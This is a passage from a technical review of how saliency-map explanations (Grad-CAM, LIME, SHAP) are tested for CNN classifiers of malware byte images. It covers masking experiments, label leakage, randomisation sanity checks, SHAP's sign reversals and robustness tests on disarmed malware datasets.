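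ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is designed to keep masked images from being unfamiliar to the network. The experimenter covers the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the covered training images. If its accuracy falls further than that of a network trained on randomly covered images, the highest-scoring pixels carry information that the network can't easily get from the rest of the image.

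However, ROAR tests a new network, not the one the map explains. Suppose two file sections identify a family equally well and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks that section, but after its removal the new network can learn to use the second and lose no accuracy. Mitu's files seem to contain a lot of this duplicate evidence. A decision tree that received only four pixel values from each image was 84.5 percent accurate, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. Removing a section might therefore have little effect in ROAR, even if the original network depended heavily on it.

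### Masking whole file sections

A masking test can also hide named parts of the program instead of individual pixels. De Jonge (2026) did this with the same 10,010 unpacked files in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The files fall into 14 classes of 715 files each. Eight classes contain Windows programs and six contain Linux programs, and each group includes one benign class. Some classes are malware families, such as Mirai, while others are broad types, such as ransomware and spyware.

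Rietveldt, whose thesis used the same files along with packed versions, describes the collection as synthetic. Its makers removed the harmful code. They also removed the debugging sections, after early experiments showed that networks concentrated on them. Rietveldt acknowledges that the samples may be more alike than real malware is.

De Jonge trained a ResNet-18 network that classified 99.93 percent of the test images correctly, which is about one error in 1,500. The next steps were as follows:

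1. Compute a Grad-CAM, a LIME and a SHAP map for every test image.
2. Stretch each map to the original size of the malware image and average its brightness along each row.
3. Give every file section the average brightness of the rows it occupies, then average these scores within each class.
4. For each class, cover the one to five sections with the highest scores and measure the network's accuracy again.

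The tests covered sections mainly with black, and random noise gave similar results. Covering only the top-ranked section lowered accuracy to 62.92 percent when SHAP chose it and to 76.96 percent when Grad-CAM did. With two sections covered, Grad-CAM's choices lowered accuracy to 38.55 percent, a larger drop than SHAP's choices caused. With three covered, accuracy was below 50 percent for all three methods. LIME's choices lowered accuracy the least throughout, but all three methods' choices lowered it more than random choices did.

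De Jonge also covered the sections with the lowest scores. Covering two of them left accuracy above 99.8 percent for every method. However, covering the three that Grad-CAM scored lowest reduced accuracy to 64.3 percent, roughly eight points below the random baseline. Sections that Grad-CAM ranked as unimportant were therefore sometimes more important than randomly chosen ones. SHAP did better, since covering its five lowest-scoring sections left accuracy at 85.7 percent.

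These results are evidence that the network depends on the sections the methods ranked highest. They are weaker evidence about the maps' fine detail, because the test masks a whole section even if only part of it is bright. The sections were also chosen from class averages, so they may not be the ones highlighted in an individual file's map.

Grad-CAM took 35 seconds to run on all the test images, compared with about 27 minutes for SHAP and 31 minutes for LIME.

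### Why .eh_frame ranked so high

For Windows programs, all three methods gave their highest scores to the .rdata, .data and .eh_frame sections. The first two hold constants and variables, which can easily differ between malware families. De Jonge found .eh_frame more surprising because it holds compiler-generated exception-handling data, which reflects how the program was built more than what it does.

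De Jonge suggests that the network may have used this section to recognise the compiler and narrow down the possible families. Such a build trace would probably be fragile, since an attacker could change tools or strip the section without changing what the malware mainly does. The section could still help even if every program came from the same compiler, because its contents depend on the number and layout of the program's functions.

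At least part of the score has a simpler explanation. The table lists the sections in the order the GNU build tools normally place them in a file. These tools are a common source of .eh_frame in Windows programs.

| Section | Usual contents | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .text | Code | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| .data | Variables | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| .rdata | Constants | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
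| .eh_frame | Exception-handling data | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| .edata | Functions offered to other programs | 0.628 | 0.199 | 0.279 |
| .idata | Functions taken from other files | 0.527 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| .CRT | Start-up data for the C library | 0.417 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| .tls | Data for separate threads | 0.389 | 0.247 | 0.190 |
| .reloc | Address corrections | 0.385 | 0.261 | 0.190 |

The Grad-CAM scores rise to a peak at .rdata and then fall steadily. If the sections appear in this order in the files, one would expect this pattern from a single bright patch around .rdata that interpolation has spread over the neighbouring sections. In a 20 kB program, one row of Grad-CAM's grid covers nearly 3,000 bytes and may include several small sections, so the high score of .eh_frame could come largely from its neighbour. SHAP's scores follow a similar pattern, while LIME's fall much more sharply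 after .rdata.

The maps of Linux programs have the same problem. SHAP gave the same average score, 0.159, to five sections, including .got, .data and .init_array. Many Linux sections are only a few bytes long, so they can share a row of pixels and receive the same score whatever the network used.

De Jonge's masking test cannot separate the effect of .eh_frame from that of its neighbours either, because the reported accuracies combine different sections for different classes. A direct test would cover only .eh_frame in the Windows files. Rietveldt came close by covering a group of sections called "Runtime & Exceptions", which by its name should include .eh_frame. The F1 score on unpacked files stayed at 1.00. Rietveldt used a separate network, which may have learned different features, but this result makes it doubtful that classifiers need .eh_frame to do well on this dataset.

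### The size of the masked sections

For a random baseline, De Jonge assigned random scores to the sections, covered the top-scoring ones, and averaged the results over five runs. This controls for the number of sections but not for their size. A large section takes up more of the image, so covering it may affect the model's output more even if its contents are no more informative. In Linux files, the randomly chosen sections will often be only a few bytes long, and covering them may barely change the output.

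De Jonge checked whether the methods favoured large sections. The correlation between a section's size and its score was low for all three methods, at 0.097 for Grad-CAM, 0.012 for LIME and 0.125 for SHAP, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. However, these values describe all sections together. The masking test uses only the highest-ranked ones, which could still be larger than average.

This could affect the SHAP result in particular. Among the ten Linux sections that Grad-CAM ranked highest, .text had the highest SHAP score. This section holds the code and is usually one of the largest. If SHAP often ranked .text as the most important section, the mask would have covered much of the image in those files. The large drop to 62.92 percent would then be weaker evidence that SHAP is more precise than Grad-CAM.

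Rietveldt's experiment shows how much controlling for size can matter. It compared noise over each group of sections with noise over random regions of the same size.

| Covered sections in unpacked files | F1, sections covered | F1, random regions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Data | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Linking and memory | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Runtime and exceptions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Header | 1.00 | 1.00 |

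Covering the code lowered the score to 0.67, but random masks of the same size lowered it even more, probably because they often covered parts of several other sections. The fall to 0.67 therefore doesn't show that the code is the most important part of the file. Covering the data sections lowered the score by only 0.02 more than covering random regions did.

The two theses are hard to reconcile fully. De Jonge's masks caused large drops when they covered the highest-scoring sections, while Rietveldt's network did well without the data sections. The networks were trained differently, and de Jonge chose sections separately for each class. Repeating de Jonge's test with random masks of equal size would show how much of the drop depends on which sections are masked.

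Even with that control, the test would show only that the network used a section. Like an occlusion map, it could not identify which property of the section mattered. It also would not show that the section was malicious, because covering a section the network relies on could also stop it from recognising either of the two benign classes.

### Faithfulness across eight image types

Bhavikatti and Stamp ran deletion and insertion tests on Grad-CAM maps for eight kinds of malware image. They trained a separate network on each kind and tested 200 images per network in ten steps. They drew the images from the whole dataset, most of which they had used for training.

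Some image types arrange the bytes along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps nearby bytes close together in the image. Byte classes are categories such as printable characters and control characters. The last column of the table shows how stable the maps are under noise, with a maximum of 1.

| Image type | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Fall in probability after masking top 20% | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
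| Byte pairs, polar | 0.609 | 0.229 | 0.448 | 0.687 |
| Entropy, Hilbert curve | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.376 | 0.818 |
| Byte classes, row by row | 0.536 | 0.118 | 0.272 | 0.944 |
| Byte pairs, square table | 0.601 | 0.106 | 0.211 | 0.835 |
| Entropy and byte classes | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.183 | 0.889 |
| Spiral | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.163 | 0.547 |
| Plain grey | 0.592 | 0.056 | 0.122 | 0.934 |
| Byte classes, Hilbert curve | 0.433 | 0.053 | 0.087 | 0.917 |

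The polar byte-pair images scored four times as high as the plain grey ones. Bhavikatti and Stamp give no random-order baseline, but by their formula, a random order would score about a tenth of the difference between the probabilities for complete and blank images. The average probability for a blank image should be about 0.06, or one in 17, because there are 17 equally common families.

The paper does not report the average probability for complete images, but its other figures give an upper limit. For plain grey images, the deletion average was 0.075, so the ten recorded values add up to 0.75. If covering more pixels never raised the average probability, its value after the second step was at most half of that, 0.375. Masking the top 20 percent lowered the average probability by 0.122, so the starting value was at most about 0.5. A random order could therefore have scored up to (0.5 −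 0.06)/10 = 0.044, not far below the maps' 0.056.

The same calculation for the polar images gives a limit of about 0.07, well below the actual score of 0.229. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM found important pixels in the polar images, but the evidence is weak for the plain grey images that most of this literature uses.

The scores also aren't a fair way to compare image types. Each type has its own network, so a low score may mean that the map is poor or that the network's evidence is spread over the whole image. Bhavikatti and Stamp also filled the masked regions with each image's average brightness, which may look fairly normal in one type of image and very strange in another.

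Accuracy and faithfulness appear to coincide in the paper's tables, although the paper describes it as a key finding that they do not. The two most accurate image types are also the two most faithful, and the least accurate type is the least faithful. The rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. Plain grey is the main exception, ranking fourth for accuracy and seventh for faithfulness. The polar images rank second for accuracy in the paper's main comparison and third in a later run, but its discussion places them seventh.

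### Stability under noise

For the stability test, Bhavikatti and Stamp added slight random noise (standard deviation 5 on the scale from 0 to 255) to 50 images of each type and computed the maps again. They repeated this five times and measured how well the new maps preserved the order of the pixels from brightest to darkest.

They call the stability ranking nearly the inverse of the faithfulness ranking and see a basic tension between the two qualities. The polar images fit this description, ranking first for faithfulness and seventh for stability, but byte classes in rows rank third for faithfulness and first for stability. With eight image types, the rank correlation of −0.33 is too weak to establish a trade-off.

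A map can be stable without being faithful. A method that always marked the top of the image would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the network. An unstable map may also be correct if the noise changes what the network uses.

Noise of this size changes about nine in ten byte values, apart from those near 0 or 255, so it would destroy most of the machine code. The maps for plain grey images still had a stability of 0.934. This is weak evidence that the network responds more to texture than to exact bytes, but Bhavikatti and Stamp do not report whether the network still predicted the same families.

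### Training on masked images

Some researchers use masks in training to improve a classifier, rather than to test a map. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues covered the parts of each image that seemed unimportant and trained a new classifier on what remained. They combined the maps of two convolutional networks and kept every pixel that scored at least about 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale in either map. The new classifier was a small Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others.

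| Dataset | F1 without masks | Best F1 with HiResCAM masks | Best F1 with Grad-CAM masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG 2015 | 0.803 | 0.892 | 0.836 |
| Malimg | 0.929 | 0.953 | 0.923 |
| VX-Zoo | 0.871 | 0.892 | 0.871 |

The paper states that every combination of masks beat the unmasked images, but on Malimg both sets of Grad-CAM masks lowered the F1 score. HiResCAM masks raised it on all three datasets. The transformer was still weaker than the convolutional networks that produced the maps. On VX-Zoo, for example, its best score was 0.892, while EfficientNetB0 and DenseNet121 had both reached 0.955 without masks.

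Brosolo and colleagues take the gains as confirmation that the convolutional networks focus on critical regions. That conclusion needs a comparison with random masks that cover the same amount of each image, which they do not report. Hiding part of the image, regardless of which part, might help a small transformer by giving it less to learn from.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did use random masks, but in training. They used cutout, a technique that adds copies of the training images with one square blacked out, to stop a network from relying too heavily on any one area. They placed the squares either at random, in dark areas of a HiResCAM map, or in bright areas, and tried squares covering 5 to 30 percent of the image. For comparison, they repeated everything on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs.

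The table gives the best average accuracy that each method reached over three training runs. All of these figures are for complete, unmasked images.

| Training images | Malware (RawMal-TF) | Photographs (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 72.83% | 62.65% |
| Originals and random cutouts | 71.55% | 62.76% |
| Originals and cutouts in dark areas | 71.43% | 63.51% |
| Originals and cutouts in bright areas | 70.66% | 60.85% |

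Every kind of cutout lowered accuracy on malware images. On photographs, cutouts in dark areas raised accuracy slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a square in a photograph often hides only background, while a square in a malware image may remove structure that helps identify the family.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the researchers tested different things. Brosolo and colleagues permanently hid the dark areas, apparently in the test images too, and tested whether the rest was enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether training on damaged copies improves a network's performance on complete files. A map could mark the right areas even if such training doesn't help. The studies also used different networks and datasets.

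The cutout experiment provides some indirect evidence about the maps. On malware, squares in bright areas gave average accuracy 0.21 to 2.00 points lower than random squares of the same size in all eight settings, so HiResCAM seems to find areas that are somewhat more useful than average. But with four copies per image and squares covering 30 percent of the image, the gap between dark and bright placement was only 1.9 points on malware, compared with 12.7 on photographs. The evidence in malware images may be more widely spread, or the maps may be worse at finding it.

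### When a map gives away the label

Training on masked or map-covered images also risks label leakage. A saliency map explains a particular class, so its shape can reveal which class the experimenter chose. If the experimenter used the correct label to choose the class, a classifier trained on these images may learn to infer the label from that shape. This leakage makes test scores too high, because the correct label of a new file is not known when its map is made.

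Suppose an experimenter averages the saliency maps within each family and uses the result to mask every file in that family. All Elkern files would then share one mask outline, and all Expiro files would share another. A classifier could learn these outlines and ignore the program bytes. It would do very well in the test but be useless in practice, because an analyst would need to know a file's family before choosing its mask.

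Brosolo and colleagues do not state whether they made one mask per file or one per family, or how they chose the masks for test files. Some of their wording suggests that they averaged over each family. They write that a value of 1 means the network uses a pixel consistently, and that they wanted to exclude areas it rarely uses. Both statements make more sense for a group of files than for a single file.

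The modest rise in F1, from 0.871 to 0.892, is evidence against severe leakage from the mask outlines. If each of the 15 families in VX-Zoo had had a distinct outline, even a small transformer should have come close to a perfect score. The outlines may have been too similar to reveal much about the family, or each file may have had its own mask.

Masks made separately for each file's predicted family could still pass on the convolutional networks' prediction, although they would not leak the correct label. This would be a legitimate way to combine classifiers, but the improvement might then come from the shape of the mask and would not prove that the hidden areas had been interfering with classification.

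The risk is clearer in Bhavikatti and Stamp's work, since all their maps are for each file's true family. They blended the coloured maps with the original images, then trained and tested new networks on these overlays. Unless they made the test overlays differently, which they do not mention, the test images contained information derived from the correct answers.

The effect on accuracy seems to have been small. In one comparison, overlays did better than the original images for four of the eight image types, although the paper reports that five were equal or better. The largest gain was for plain grey images, from 0.542 to 0.602. But in the paper's earlier results, the original grey images scored 0.592 and the overlays 0.566. The score for the original images therefore differed by 0.050 between the two runs, almost as much as the supposed gain of 0.060.

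In the earlier results, no overlay scored higher than its original. For four types the two scores were identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for separately trained networks and may be a reporting error. Strong leakage should have produced large and consistent gains, so these figures suggest that the maps leaked little information. They also provide little support for the paper's claim that overlays are an enhanced form of malware image.

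Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided the problem by computing maps for the family that the network predicted and by placing cutouts only in training images. Their validation images therefore contained no information from the map or the label. De Jonge's masks did depend on the correct class, but the network was not trained on masked images, so it could not learn to associate the masks with classes.

A researcher could test for leakage by training a classifier on the maps alone. If maps for the true family gave much higher accuracy than maps for the predicted family, the label would be leaking. Bhavikatti and Stamp did something close to the first step when they trained a random forest on 50 measurements for each map. It was 29.4 percent accurate, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. But 32 of the measurements described the texture of the original image in the highlighted areas, so the result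 does not show how much of the accuracy came from the maps and how much from the images.

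## Randomisation and noise tests: does the map depend on the model?

A randomisation test erases what the network has learned and keeps the image unchanged, whereas a masking test changes only the image. If the saliency map stays the same after randomisation, it reflects only the image and the network's general design, so it can't show an analyst why the trained network classified the file as it did.

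### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests. One randomises the weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until the whole network is random, and compare each new map with the original.

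In the other test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of its training images. It could do so only by memorising those images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

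They tried both tests on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing, and the weight test also on a large network for photographs.

| Method | How it scores a pixel or region | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the class score at each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last layer's channels | Map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | As the gradient, but with negative values set to zero at every ReLU | Hardly any change |
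| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Hardly any change |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel value, relative to a baseline, times an average gradient | Similar outline, different signs |

The result in the last row depends on how the maps are compared. In the Integrated Gradients map of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions, but stayed much higher when it ignored them. A malware map that shows only brightness may therefore hide changes in sign.

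Of the six methods common in malware-image studies, this experiment covered only Grad-CAM. The result also applies to HiResCAM in networks that pool the last convolutional layer, because the two maps are then identical. LIME and SHAP can pass the randomisation test trivially, by producing a blank map. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that both did so on a fully randomised ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer depended on which superpixels were visible.

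### Structure without learning

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no trained network, yet its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

They explained the resemblance using a network with one small filter, followed by ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on whether its output is positive at the neighbouring positions. The filter's output has the same sign throughout a uniform area but can change sign at an edge.

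Malware images have many such edges, for instance where black padding meets the next file section. Suppose a dark section of value 10 lies above a bright one of value 200. An untrained filter happens to have the weights −2 for the pixel above, 1 for the pixel itself and 0.5 for the pixel below. Down one column, across the boundary, the gradients are:

| Pixel value | Filter output | After ReLU | Gradient of the score |
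|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −5 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | −1 |
| 200 | 280 | 280 | 1.5 |
| 200 | −100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 200 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

The map marks the boundary between the sections even though the filter is untrained. Other random weights would give different values, and some would leave the boundary unmarked, but a real network has many filters, so some of them would probably mark it.

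Grad-CAM's grid is usually too coarse to trace an edge, but a network with random weights can still respond differently to black padding and to static, so its map may follow the layout of the file. An analyst could easily see a bright patch line up with a file section and wrongly conclude that the network had learned to recognise that section.

If the software represents black as 0 and uses a black baseline, methods that multiply by the pixel value give every zero byte a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Padding then looks unimportant on every map, even if the network relies on it.

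### Objections to the weight test

A map may also be right even if it stays the same after the network is randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, in which case their similar maps would both be right. The same could happen with a program file that is half padding, if both networks respond mainly to the other half.

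Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, they put photographs from two groups of objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. This method had failed the test on ordinary images but passed it here, as did the plain gradient. They conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

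In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A map of pure noise scores very well because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Gradient maps are often noisy, which may partly explain why they scored so well. In a masking test that replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, guided backpropagation described the trained network better than the plain gradient did.

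Their other objection concerns the randomised network. When only the later layers are random, strong activations from the earlier layers still tend to dominate the output. Suppose two groups contain equally many activations, and those in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, the probability that the weak group's total is at least as large is

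1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03.

A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original shape. Skip connections in ResNets are another reason to expect this, because they carry signals around the randomised layers. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

### Repairs and recent results

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. Smooth MPRT averages the maps of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing networks, which reduces the effect of noise in the maps. It also randomises from the input upwards, which removes the strong early activations first. For malware images, the added noise may cause new problems because it turns black padding into faint static.

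Efficient MPRT compares only the trained network with a fully random one. It measures the entropy of each map's values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a map of a random network should be more disordered.

The repairs changed the rankings considerably, and efficient MPRT placed guided backpropagation above the gradient methods. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all of them passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across their settings, and efficient MPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74, a modest improvement. In some settings, Grad-CAM still ranked below a random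 map.

Results from 2026 show that the outcome of a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the weight test on 40 apple images from a crop-disease dataset. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 when only the classifier was random and 0.18 when the whole network was. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies, still had a correlation of 0.81 when the classifier and the last feature block were random. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two measures gave conflicting results for one kind of map. The cosine similarity before and after randomisation was 0.963, which by itself would suggest a clear failure, but the brightest tenth of the two maps overlapped by only 10.9 percent, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity even when their bright regions differ.

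### Running the tests on malware images

A search of arXiv found no study that ran either test on malware images, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. The weight test would take little work, since it needs no retraining and no labels for malicious code.

An experimenter should compare the 49 Grad-CAM cells before the software stretches them over the image. Stretching turns them into 50,176 pixels without adding information, so even a chance resemblance would appear highly statistically significant. Between two unrelated sets of 49 values, a rank correlation beyond ±0.28 occurs about once in 20 comparisons, and more often if neighbouring cells tend to be alike. Averaging over many files would make the result more reliable.

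The comparison should also include a map that is bound to fail the randomisation test. *READ* (2026), a study of video networks, used one that always marks the centre, and its correlation stayed at 1.00 after randomisation. An edge detector would suit malware images because it would show how much of a map can come from section boundaries alone.

Results from shuffling labels are harder to interpret. Families such as Vtflooder consist of near-copies, and resizing can make some of them almost identical. If two such files receive different labels, the network must memorise tiny differences or fail to fit the training data. Its map could then change because the task now involves telling near-copies apart, so removing them first would make the test fairer.

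### Earlier criteria from security research

Security researchers had already set broader criteria for explanations, but the two main studies are several years old and neither used malware images. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four neural-network systems. Two detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code.

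They compared six methods, including LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, and LEMNA, a method similar to LIME but designed for security. Their criteria were accuracy, sparsity (marking only a few features), completeness (giving a usable result for every file), stability, speed and resistance to attack. The table gives averages over the four systems. Its accuracy column shows how much of the prediction score remains as the top features are removed.

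| Method | Remaining score (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

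Warnecke and colleagues recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP. The perfect overlap of the three gradient and backward-pass methods shows only that they involve no random sampling. LIME and SHAP did worst on raw Android bytecode, where their overlaps were 0.040 and 0.007 respectively. Some of those files had about half a million features, far too many for a few hundred altered copies to cover. Image software reduces this problem by grouping pixels into superpixels.

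The explanations also exposed likely shortcuts. One Android detector treated a combination of touchscreen support, an ordinary launcher entry and internet permission as a sign that an app was benign, although malicious apps often have these features too. The result for the bytecode detector was more encouraging, as LRP and Integrated Gradients marked the same instruction sequence in every sample of the GoldDream family. The instructions were ordinary ones, such as checking the length of an array, but Warnecke and colleagues found their purpose in the surrounding function, which intercepts text messages and calls and stores the information before the malware sends it to a server. An explanation can thus lead an analyst to malicious code, at least when it marks individual instructions.

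Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce rules, Anchor and LORE. They used five collections of Android malware and 295 features, such as permissions and calls to system functions. The main classifier was a random forest, and they had three criteria:

- **Stability:** similar models should give similar explanations for the same app.
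- **Robustness:** apps assigned to the same family should have more similar explanations than apps from different families.
- **Effectiveness:** changing the top features should change the prediction.

LIME did best overall. LIME and SHAP both had stability scores of around 0.85, far above those reported by Warnecke and colleagues. The number of features cannot fully explain the gap, because LIME's overlap was only 0.446 on their PDF detector, which had just 135 features. The models, software settings and definitions of stability also differed, so a stability score depends on the whole setup, not just the explanation method.

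Fan and colleagues filtered out the advertising libraries that apps in a family share. Otherwise, their robustness criterion would have favoured a method that always marked such a library. They added effectiveness as a criterion because an edge detector could be stable and robust without explaining anything. The noise-stability scores that Bhavikatti and Stamp gave for eight image types likewise cannot show that a map explains the model. Roy and Di Troia report in *Discriminative Regions and Adversarial Sensitivity in CNN-Based Malware Image Classification* that very small pixel changes can alter a network's verdict, so instability is ambiguous too.

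### The 2026 case against relying on SHAP

In September 2026, Mohseni and colleagues went beyond these comparisons by showing how SHAP can mislead even when the software calculates its values correctly. Besides the dilution of credit among duplicate features, they proved that conditional SHAP can reverse the sign of a feature the detector never uses.

Suppose a detector uses only a file's entropy, and the table also records whether the file has a digital signature. For these two features, the signature's SHAP value is

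½ × (average output for files with the same signature status − average output for all files).

The same detector runs on two datasets and ignores signatures in both. In the first, its average output is 0.5, but signed files are mostly simple tools with an average of 0.3. A signature therefore gets ½ × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.10 and looks like evidence that a file is harmless. In the second, signed files are mostly compressed installers with an average of 0.8, and the value becomes +0.15.

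Mohseni and colleagues also measured how strongly real file features depend on one another. In two datasets, byte counts, text strings and entropy formed a correlated group, which is a problem for conditional SHAP. In a third, features such as headers and imports were informative mainly in combination, which is a problem for interventional SHAP. They conclude that SHAP is a limited diagnostic that requires a stated data distribution and a check by someone who knows malware. The exact results don't carry over to SHAP maps of images, but those maps also need an independent check.

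### When several methods agree

Computing several maps and trusting the regions where they agree may not settle the matter, because agreement is often low. For the vulnerability detector, Warnecke and colleagues found that all six methods chose different top-ten features. Fan and colleagues measured an average similarity below 0.3, where 1 means identical explanations. For one app, with the same classifier, LIME counted permission to read text messages as evidence for malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

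High agreement counts as evidence only if the methods could easily have disagreed. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must agree on a pooled network, so using both adds no evidence. LIME and Kernel SHAP both hide regions of the image, and an unsuitable filler can distort both maps in the same way. Methods that multiply by pixel values all leave black padding dark.

Averaging can also make different maps seem to agree. Suppose one map marks only the first half of a file section and another marks only the second half, equally brightly. The maps have no bright pixel in common, but their averages for the section are identical. De Jonge's averages for nine Windows sections give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between Grad-CAM and SHAP. This shows that the two methods ranked the sections similarly, but they may have marked different bytes within them. A stronger check would compare a Grad-CAM map with the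 results of a well-controlled masking test.

### What passing establishes

If randomising the detector's weights changes the map, the map depends on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this dependence as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. For example, randomising the detector in the signature example would generally change the value that conditional SHAP gives the signature, so the method could pass the test while crediting a feature that the detector ignores.

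An even simpler case is a faithful saliency map with its brightness reversed, so that the most important regions are black and the least important are white. Reversing the maps of both the trained and the random network does not change the rank correlation between them. The reversed map therefore gets the same result in the weight test as the faithful one, although an analyst who followed it would look at the bytes that mattered least.

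## Packing and build changes: what has the detector learned?

Malware writers change their files by packing them, and experimenters can make similar changes to find out which property a detector relies on. These experiments test the detector itself, so their results limit what its saliency maps can mean. For example, if a detector works equally well when every instruction in a file is scrambled, a bright code section on its map can't mean that the detector recognises instructions.

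### Texture and shape in photographs

Much of the thinking about texture comes from research on photographs. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They made these with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. For a cat with elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 percent, and none of its top three answers was a cat. People mostly identified the pictures by shape. After training on repainted photographs, the same type of network also relied on shape, so its preference depended on the training images as well as its design.

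Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in this experiment. The repainted texture still contained pieces of outline, and it covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when the two conflict, and the network may still need the other cue.

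Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one property at a time and measured how much of its normal accuracy each network kept.

| Property weakened | Method | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffle the squares of a 3 by 3 grid | 83.2% | 96.5% |
| Local shape | Shuffle the squares of a 6 by 6 grid | 27.6% | 76.3% |
| Texture | Smooth the surfaces but keep the edges | 79.5% | 97.9% |
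| Colour | Convert to grey | 92.4% | 99.9% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A newer training recipe raised the ResNet-50 figure for local shape to 61.8 percent.

The comparison is not quite even. By their own measurements, a similar smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing the texture completely might reduce the network's performance much more.

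The results may not apply to malware images, which contain no objects. Their edges are mostly boundaries between file sections, and the image width determines which bytes lie above one another. Smoothing also means something different for bytes. On ordinary PC processors, byte 85 is an instruction that saves a register, and byte 139 begins one that copies data. Their average, 112, begins a conditional jump.

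Burgert and colleagues found that how much networks rely on texture varies with the kind of image. Networks trained on pictures of land taken from above lost far more accuracy when the texture was weakened, perhaps because fields and residential areas are largely textures. Malware images may be more like these pictures than like photographs of cats, but only tests on malware images can confirm this.

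### Reversing the bytes and the rows

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robustness of CNN-based malware byteplot classification under standard image transformations*, Tănăsescu (2026) ran such tests on the collection of disarmed programs that de Jonge and Rietveldt used. A ResNet-18 network classified at least 99.95 percent of the unaltered images correctly. Tănăsescu then altered the test images without retraining the network. The table gives the results for grey images, where guessing among the 14 classes would score about 7 percent.

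| Change to the image | Effect on the file's bytes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror from left to right | Reverses the bytes within each row | 96% |
| Flip from top to bottom | Reverses the order of the rows | 40% |
| Both | Reverses the whole file | 37% |
| Rotate by 10 degrees | No equivalent | 48–49% |

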